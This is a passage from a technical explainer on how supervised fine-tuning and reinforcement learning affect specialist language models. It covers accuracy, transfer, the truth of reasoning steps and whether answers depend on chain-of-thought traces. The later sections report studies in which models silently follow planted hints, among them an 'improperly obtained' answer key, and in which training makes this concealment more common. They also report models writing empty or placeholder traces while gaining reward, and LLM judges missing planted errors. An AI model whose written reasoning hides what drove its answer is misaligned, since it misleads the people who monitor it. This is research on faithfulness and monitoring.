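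At the second hospital, accuracy fell by 7 points for the better SFT model and by about 2 for the GRPO model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger drop to SFT memorising features peculiar to the first hospital. They did not train an SFT model on the yes-or-no answers alone, so GPT-4o's traces could also be the cause. Their description of the training is inconsistent. They present GRPO as a replacement for SFT in the methods, but in the limitations they mention a reference model that had already been through SFT on the checked traces. If GRPO started from that model, the comparison is between SFT and SFT followed by GRPO.

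Two cardiologists read 100 of ECG-R1's explanations and judged that 88% gave a sound clinical basis for the diagnosis. They did not read explanations from the SFT models, so this does not show that GRPO improved ECG-R1's explanations.

### Planning and reviewing clinical trials

Some developers use each method for the tasks that suit it. In *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built training data for eight tasks in planning and reviewing trials. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B on all eight with SFT, then added GRPO only for searching the medical literature and estimating how many patients a trial needs.

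In literature search, for example, many different queries can find the same studies, so there is no single text for the model to imitate. During GRPO, the model sent its queries to PubMed, and its main reward was the share of relevant studies that appeared in the first 100 results. For sample size, the reward depended on how far the estimate was from the number in the real trial.

| Task | Training | Untrained open-weight models | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3-8B |
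|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a trial will finish (balanced accuracy) | SFT | 52–56% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| Find relevant studies (share in first 100 results) | SFT, then GRPO | 17–19% | 32% | 31% |
| Estimate sample size (average error in patients) | SFT, then GRPO | 575–1,770 | 394 | 356 |

SFT alone produced gains of 16 points or more on predicting whether a trial will finish. On evidence summaries, it raised Qwen3-8B to about 82%, while the general-purpose models scored between 67% and 74%. Wang and colleagues say that SFT was not enough for search and sample size, but they report no SFT-only scores for those tasks. The improvements there came from SFT and GRPO combined, and these figures don't show how much GRPO contributed.

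### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Training can raise accuracy by giving a model a new ability or by making it use an existing one more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, as in the gene-editing study, because many attempts can reveal abilities that the model rarely uses.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

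In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given more attempts, which in mathematics took tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. The trained model's solutions were also ones that the base model would have been likely to write.

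Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models could still solve. The untrained model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained by SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored clearly higher than its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that such traces can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning as currently practised mostly makes a model better at finding solutions already within its range. Researchers often call this effect of reinforcement learning "sharpening".

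Later papers dispute how general this is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the model initially could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, so the total did not show the gains. When updates used only the problems with the lowest success rates, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on two difficult tests. This suggests that the fall in pass@k comes partly from training too long on problems the model has already mastered.

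*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening the skills a model already has can create new abilities. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the solution less than once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model can then solve problems it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

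Other work supports the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the abilities most at risk are those the model shows only rarely, because a small group of samples may contain no correct output to reinforce. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on questions that require these abilities. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training sharpens what the starting model can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limits of its ability.

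GRPO clearly made the model more reliable in Chaudhry's counting experiment. Average accuracy on one sampled attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98.0%, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. But the untrained model left only two problems unsolved, so this test could hardly have detected a new ability.

Reliability matters a great deal to someone who asks a specialist model one question and reads one answer. A correctness reward can teach a model to recall more reliably a drug interaction that it sometimes gets right, but it is a poor way to teach an interaction that was never in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on text containing the fact is more direct.

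### Transfer to unseen tasks

SFT also tends to transfer less well to tasks that differ from the training examples, as the second hospital's results suggested. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested this with puzzles about order. A typical puzzle names some people in a line, states who is in front in each neighbouring pair, and asks whether one person is in front of another. The puzzles ranged from 4 to 1,024 names. The same puzzle can use other relations, such as "older than" or "arrived earlier than", without changing the logic.

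Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on some relations and tested it on others. SFT reached 100% on the relations in its training data. The table shows the results for "in front of" and "behind", which were not in the training data for either method. Guessing would score 50%. The reworded puzzles state some of the same facts the other way round, for example "Bob is behind Amy" instead of "Amy is in front of Bob".

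| Training | Original puzzles (%) | Reworded puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| SFT, three versions | 54.5–56.4 | 54.5–56.6 |
| GRPO | 81.2 | 75.1 |

After GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter model matched a 27-billion-parameter model without this training, which scored 81.4% on the original puzzles. Jiang and Zhai ran GRPO twice and report the run that did better on their main measure of consistency across relations. The other run reached 78.1% on the original puzzles, so the choice of run makes little difference.

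Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that this comparison between SFT and GRPO is not matched. One SFT version was trained on 45,600 examples covering six relations, while GRPO used 600 puzzles covering 19. Training on about three times as many relations could by itself make a model less dependent on particular words. Training an SFT model on the same 19 relations would have tested this.

GRPO's gain seems to have come from correcting a bias towards answering "yes" that had hidden an ability the model already had. Only 28 of the 600 training steps had any effect, because on all the others the four sampled answers to each version of the puzzle were identical. That is probably too few updates to have taught the model the logic of order from scratch. Before training, the model answered "yes" to 96% of the shorter front-and-behind puzzles, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. After a version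 of GRPO that rewarded only correctness, that share fell to 64%. Jiang and Zhai could also recover the right answer to short puzzles from the model's internal activity before training, even when its output was wrong.

The improvement did not extend to the longest lists. GRPO training used puzzles with 16 to 128 names. From 256 names upwards, the model's answers to the original and reworded versions of a puzzle agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it said "yes" or "no" overall. The models in this comparison answered with a single word, so the gain on shorter lists came without any written explanation.

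## Whether the reasoning steps are true and informative

A step in an explanation can be false, or it can be true but useless, such as a remark that a patient with a vitamin deficiency needs that vitamin. A reasoning trace can have many steps of one kind and few of the other, so a single score would mix up the two problems. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) therefore scores medical traces separately for whether the facts are correct and for how much each step helps towards the answer.

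### Cutting a trace into steps

GPT-4o first splits a trace into numbered steps. If a step relies on a medical fact, GPT-4o turns the fact into a question, looks up the answer in a collection of medical textbooks, and judges whether the step agrees with what it found. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree. If a trace has $t$ steps, and $k_i$ is 1 when step $i$ agrees with the textbook and 0 when it does not, then

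$$\text{Knowledge Index}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_i.$$

A false statement lowers this score but does not affect reasoning recall, the score used with the case reports. GPT-4o does the splitting, searching and judging, so a mistake at any stage affects the result.

Information Gain needs the correct answer but no textbook. A separate model reads the question and the first $i$ steps, and the software records the perplexity that this model assigns to the correct answer. Perplexity is 1 when a model is certain of the answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. A one-token answer with a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

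$$\text{Information Gain}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1}-\mathrm{PPL}_i\big)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0-\mathrm{PPL}_t}{t},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_0$ is the perplexity before the first step. The intermediate values cancel, so only the first value, the last value and the number of steps matter.

### A false step that helps

Suppose a model answers the thiamine question in three steps. The perplexities here are invented for illustration.

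| Step | True? | Perplexity of "thiamine" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| His signs suggest Wernicke's encephalopathy. | Yes | 4 → 2 | 2 |
| Thiamine speeds up the breakdown of alcohol in the blood. | No | 2 → 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Vitamin K helps blood to clot. | Yes | 1.25 → 1.25 | 0 |

The Knowledge Index is 2/3 (67%), and the Information Gain is 2.75/3 (0.92). The second step is false, but it makes the correct answer more likely by putting "thiamine" next to "alcohol". The third step is true but does not make the correct answer more likely.

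Information Gain penalises thoroughness. If the model adds three true sentences explaining why the other vitamins do not fit, and the perplexity stays at 1.25, the score halves to 0.46, even though a doctor might well prefer the longer version. A trace whose only step is "The answer is thiamine" gets the highest score, nearly 3, because it takes the perplexity from 4 to almost 1. The Knowledge Index has the opposite weakness, since a model can raise it by adding safe but unnecessary facts. The three extra sentences raise it from 67% to 83%, although the false claim is still there.

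### Medical facts before and after training

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* applied both scores to Qwen2.5-7B. SFT used about 40,000 medical questions with reasoning traces from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project. Reinforcement learning used PPO on the same questions with only their answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Training | Knowledge Index (%) | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, mathematics |
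|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| SFT | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Reinforcement learning raised the Knowledge Index by more than 10 points without showing the model any medical explanations. The paper's explanation is that training steers the model away from reasoning that contains false facts. In its example, a patient has lost hearing after chemotherapy. The model trained only with SFT incorrectly identifies carboplatin as the cause and states that the drug works by producing free radicals. After further reinforcement learning, the model correctly chooses cisplatin. Thapa and colleagues suggested the same explanation for GRPO's gains on knowledge questions.

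The fall in Information Gain after SFT is harder to interpret. If SFT left the total drop in perplexity unchanged but made traces 1.8 times as long, the score would fall from 0.39 to 0.22. The paper finds that SFT adds redundant steps, but a careful extra step would lower the score as much as a redundant one. The score also depends heavily on which tests are averaged. The 0.22 matches the mean of three of the five medical tests in the paper's table. The mean of all five is 2.35, because MedMCQA scores 9.29. The separate model used to measure perplexity is the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the text scored in the first row.

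The results for reinforcement learning after SFT are less encouraging for the explanations.

| Test | Accuracy, SFT → SFT and RL (%) | Knowledge Index, SFT → SFT and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 55.5 → 64.0 | 57.9 → 59.2 |
| MedQA | 62.6 → 71.6 | 67.7 → 69.2 |
| PubMedQA | 71.2 → 78.4 | 59.7 → 55.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 59.1 → 68.3 | 68.5 → 71.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 15.6 → 17.8 | 63.2 → 65.9 |
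| Average | 52.8 → 60.0 | 63.4 → 64.2 |

(The paper's text gives the final average accuracy as 54.06%, but the five scores in its table average 60.02%.)

After the first round of training, accuracy rose by about 7 points, but the Knowledge Index rose by less than 1. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose by 7 points while the share of reasoning steps that agreed with the textbooks fell by nearly 5. So most of the factual improvement came in the first round, whichever method it used, and little of the later accuracy gain came from truer steps.

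Information Gain can rise while a model gets worse. In the same experiment with a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 31.5% and the Knowledge Index fell by 2 points, but Information Gain rose slightly. Older measures are no more useful. ROSCOE, which compares the wording of each step with the question, gave the same average faithfulness score, 0.781, before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

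### Why rewarding answers might be enough

STaR relied on the assumption that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this assumption into a theorem about GRPO. Suppose that a share $c$ of a model's outputs to a question contain sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. If the reward depends only on the answer and the group is large, the average advantages are

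$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{unsound}}=\frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average, even though no one checks it.

How strongly it does so depends on how easy the question is to get right by accident. The table uses $c = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.9$.

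| Unsound reasoning reaches the right answer | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | +1.05 | −0.70 |
| 50% of the time | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| 95% of the time | −0.12 | +0.08 |

The first row resembles a competition problem with a numerical answer. The second resembles a multiple-choice question where word association rules out some options, and training favours sound reasoning half as strongly. In the last row, a shortcut gives the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, so training favours the shortcut. The thiamine question could be like this for a model that has learned to link alcohol with thiamine. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, writing that a bias from pretraining may happen to give the right answer and that training could then reinforce it.

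The theorem also describes averages over large groups, but many small projects sample only four outputs per question. A single update can therefore still favour unsound reasoning, as in the thiamine example.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

To test the idea, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. It works like pass@k, but an attempt counts only if the answer is correct and an LLM judge also finds the reasoning correct. The judge, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, checked each solution three times.

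They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. Ordinary pass@k had given the untrained model credit for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. For example, on an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of the diagonals in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

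The advantage was much smaller on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the untrained model could already solve the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Improvements in reasoning may therefore not carry over to a new field.

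The researchers also repeated the DAPO training and examined the model's reasoning throughout. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, so the reward provided almost no further training signal on them. A substantial fraction of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

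### What the judge misses

All of this evidence depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged them with simple, controlled text edits. They gave the original and damaged versions to the same judge and to two larger models, with the judge's original instructions plus two lines about the language of the problem. The table shows how many solutions each judge accepted.

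| Version of the solution | Original judge (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number in the middle changed | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Correct answer replaced by a wrong one throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

A wrong number in the middle of the working made no detectable difference to any of the judges. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered their ratings by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges penalized a wrong final answer, but less so when the same wrong number also ran through the working, even though that version contains more errors. They seem mainly to check whether the text and the answer agree. The original judge accepted most wrong answers, whether or not the working matched them.

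This weakens the evidence from CoT-Pass@K without disproving it. One altered number is a smaller error than treating a rhombus as a square, and some readers would consider it a slip. The judges also respond to differences between real solutions. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the correct-answer solutions from the older Qwen2.5 models and about 5% of those from newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K shrank from 19.7 points on the older models to 4.1 on the newer ones. The score cannot show whether newer models reason better or write errors that the judge is less likely to detect.

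### Fault diagnosis, medicine and law

Judging a trace is easier when there is reference reasoning to compare it with. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) made this comparison outside mathematics, on faults in ventilation systems, respiratory illness and insider-trading cases. Qwen3-8B had to reason from the evidence to a mechanism and then to a conclusion. A trace counted as correct only if every step was correct when checked against the reference. Three people who did not know which method had produced each trace agreed with the automatic scoring about 91% to 92% of the time.

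The first two columns of figures are averages over the three fields. The last column is the first divided by the second. If a correct path always ends in the correct conclusion, this ratio is the share of correct conclusions reached by a fully correct path.

| Training | Fully correct path (%) | Correct conclusion (%) | Share of correct conclusions with a correct path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 37.6 | 70 |
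| SFT on traces | 52.6 | 68.2 | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning on the conclusion only | 48.1 | 70.5 | 68 |

After training that rewarded only the conclusion, the model produced nearly twice as many fully correct reasoning paths as before, which is consistent with the theorem. But its correct conclusions were no more likely than before to be backed by sound reasoning. In all three fields, reinforcement learning produced more correct conclusions than SFT but fewer correct reasoning paths.

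These figures come from baselines in a paper that promotes a different method, so the baselines may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. What the figures show also depends on which model reinforcement learning started from. If it started from the SFT model, it damaged some of the reasoning that SFT had taught, but if it started from the untrained model, it improved the reasoning, though less than SFT did.

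### Steps that disappear

Answer rewards can improve reasoning steps when a model is already fairly good at them and guessing rarely works. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked yes-or-no variables. An answer within 0.01 of the true probability earned 0.8 of the reward, and the correct format earned the other 0.2. An LLM judge, o4-mini, examined 80 traces for each type of question before and after training.

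After training, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters made fewer derivation errors, such as assuming that two linked variables were independent. They also more often added up the possibilities for one or two variables at a time, which is less error-prone than writing out one huge sum. The judge was not very reliable on errors, agreeing with one of the researchers on 25 of 30 traces, but the drop in errors was large.

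By contrast, the model with 3 billion parameters tried to work through the calculation before training and nearly always failed. After training, it often stated a number with no working. In terms of the theorem, its attempts at reasoning were hardly more likely to succeed than a guess, so the reward did not favor reasoning over guessing.

Reasoning steps can also disappear while accuracy rises. In *From Chains to Graphs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning as a graph, in which each line links one statement to the next, so that a reader can see which statements support each conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on about 10,000 such graphs, then with GRPO, rewarding the required template and the correct answer. Accuracy on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test whose training questions they had used, fell from 49.2% to 42.1% after SFT, then rose to 56.7%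 after GRPO. On the four other tests, GRPO changed accuracy by 3 points or less.

After GRPO, the graphs became too concise and sometimes left out intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and complete reasoning in small models. They did not count the missing steps, and their prompt asked for reasoning that was "just enough to justify your answer", which may have encouraged the omissions. The format reward did not prevent these omissions, because a graph with a missing step still fits the template. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar change on tasks such as matrix manipulation, where traces often shrank to a general plan even when accuracy improved.

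The choice of algorithm may affect how much reasoning a model still writes after training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models compared research ideas and predicted which would be more successful. Two models started at 37.5% accuracy after SFT on reasoning traces, and both reached about 71% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with DAPO kept writing coherent reasoning, while the one trained with Dr. GRPO wrote less and less during training and often ended up giving superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

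## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

In the gene-editing study, a trained model wrote that researchers do not usually alter the PAM, then chose the option that they should. The explanation supports a different option, so the answer can't have followed from it. More often the explanation and the answer agree, and a reader can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the explanation. In the thiamine example, a model whose answer was already fixed could still write an accurate textbook paragraph that had no effect on the answer.

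This can happen because the model, when it produces the answer, can draw directly on the question as well as on the explanation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, list three properties that a faithful trace should have:

- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer.
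- **Sufficiency:** the trace alone is enough to determine the answer.

The textbook paragraph about thiamine is sufficient but not necessary.

### Cutting traces short and planting errors

One simple way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to stop it partway through the trace and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same as it would have been at the end, the rest of the trace made no difference. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this after every sentence on eight multiple-choice tests, using a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

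On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger one did, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the models reached their answers, so their test can show that a trace has no effect on the answer but can't prove that a trace is faithful.

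In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct trace and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer.

| Test | Normal accuracy (%) | Wrong answer after a planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Exam knowledge | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9 | 40.9 |

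The harder the test was for the model, the more its answer depended on the trace. The errors were wrong numbers in arithmetic and mostly false statements elsewhere, but the type of error explains little of the difference between tests. False statements in school arithmetic led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, and wrong numbers in harder arithmetic did so in 64.5%.

If the model still gets the right answer despite an error in the trace, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. These are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu's LLM judge classed between 4% and 89% of such cases as the model ignoring the error, depending on the instructions they gave it.

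On medical questions, the answer seems to depend only weakly on the written reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed clinically important details in questions, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". The models' reasoning traces mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. Corrupting the traces also left accuracy almost unchanged for nearly all the models tested, which included Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and several models specialised in medicine.

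### Planted hints

Another test checks completeness by asking the model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have influenced it, so a complete trace should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026), which adapts the test, includes typical hints. One attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another hides it in the question's metadata, and a third presents it as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key.

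Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when models used a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised this rate at first, but it then levelled off well below 100%.

In a later experiment, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *CRoS*) found no overall improvement. They trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles using GRPO with the usual correctness and format rewards. The table shows how often the model's traces acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

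| Source of the hint | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grading information | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Someone's opinion | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Metadata | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Improperly obtained answer | 49.7 | 45.5 |
| Average | 20.2 | 18.8 |

Training can also teach a model to use hints without mentioning them. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score it would get by always copying the hint. It increasingly followed wrong hints, but its traces seldom mentioned them. In a second experiment, they trained a Qwen model on ordinary mathematics without hints and tested it with wrong ones. As training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed.

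The researchers largely fixed this without changing the reward. They let only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the weight update, so that training would improve the answer through the trace. The Qwen model followed wrong hints about as often as before, but when it did, the trace now contained the hinted value about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions without hints was the same as after ordinary training.

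Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test classes incomplete explanations as unfaithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to argue for vitamin B12 in its trace and then choose B12 because of that argument. The answer would depend on the trace even though the trace never mentioned the hint. In their experiments, the hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% in one.

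They also found that when Gemma-3-4B answered the same question 16 times, it mentioned the professor at least once in about 90% of cases. This suggests that the model can often report the influence but leaves it out of most answers, so someone who reads a single explanation is likely to miss it. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts hardly helped. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that developers should not present a trace as an account of the model's reasoning without further checks, though it remains useful for communication and monitoring.

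### Causal importance and sufficiency across 40 tasks

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* is the most direct study of how rewarding correct answers affects the answer's dependence on the written reasoning. It measures the necessity and sufficiency of the reasoning before and after training.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) refines the truncation test by tracking the probability of the answer. Suppose that a model answers question $x$ with a trace of $T$ tokens and then an answer $a$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to $a$ after only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole trace. Then

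$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 from the first token on, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the second, the divergence is about 0.42 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.21. If the probability jumps only at the last token, CIR is close to 0.42. A model therefore gets a lower score if it settles on an answer early and uses the rest of the trace to check it.

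Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. Software deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace, leaving $t'$. The verifier then follows the trace to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

$$\mathrm{SR}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat a(x,t')=\hat a(t')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat a$ is the verifier's answer. A low average means that the traces are too vague to follow without the question. A high average is weaker evidence of quality, because a trace can point clearly to an answer even if some of its steps are missing or wrong.

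The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of computer-generated problem, such as small sudokus, matrix rotations and geometry. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples and rewarded only the answer.

| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between starting and final values | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between its change and the accuracy gain | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

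After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the probability of the answer. Models whose answers depended on the trace before training tended to stay that way, and other models rarely developed this dependence. Larger accuracy gains came with clearer traces, though clarity improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Larger gains did not reliably come with answers that depended more on the trace.

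Some traces became almost empty. On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B's trace was a single sentence saying that the player had to solve the puzzle. Llama-3.2-3B's trace on the same task was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. Dr. GRPO was tested on five tasks and produced traces very similar to GRPO's.

### Tasks that need no written reasoning

These results could mean that training taught the model to neglect useful reasoning, or that the tasks never needed it. To find out, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the models trained to answer directly. Where at least one measure had ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.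 So in many of the low-scoring cases, the model had learned to solve the problem without written reasoning and produced a trace only because the format required one.

Some problems can't be solved without written reasoning, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can do one after another. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in the next pass. If the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the problem, any model of fixed depth will need written reasoning once the problem is large enough, however it was trained.

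One study tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning, using a task equivalent to following an object through 32 rotations and naming which of 60 positions it ends in. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, small models were right 71% to 80% of the time with their reasoning traces intact. Replacing the traces with uninformative text lowered accuracy to between 1.4% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. On competition mathematics, erasing the traces of larger open-weight models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

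*Outcome Rewards* also includes a run on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Whether rewarding answers leads to low scores, as it did on the puzzles, therefore depends on the task and the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model.

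The steps could still be false even if both scores were high. One trace printed from the end of the MATH run calculates the area of a region bounded by four lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the trace gets the corners wrong and describes a triangle, which also happens to have an area of 4.5.

Specialist exams are probably closer to tasks that need little reasoning than to competition mathematics, since Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled few medical questions as mainly reasoning. A model trained on such exams may therefore have little need for its explanation when choosing an answer.

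### Training on a few traces, or rewarding the two measures

*Outcome Rewards* then tried to repair the traces on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. SFT on a few of these traces served as a kind of cold start before reinforcement learning. The traces left out the final answers, so the model being trained practised only the reasoning. The values below are approximate averages at the end of reinforcement learning.

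| Traces used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was about 30% without the traces and roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. Two examples are too few to teach a model a task, but they can show it how to write out the steps, which reinforcement learning can then build on. On matrix problems, for instance, the model began writing out the matrix after each operation instead of only listing the operations. With 512 traces, the model may also have learned some of o3-mini's methods, so part of the gain could come from new knowledge.

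The other remedy needs no example traces. The researchers added either CIR or SR to the reward for the correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}.$$

To save computing time, CIR was calculated at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Weights of 1 worked best. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model could almost never solve, because that reward contains no information about how to solve them.

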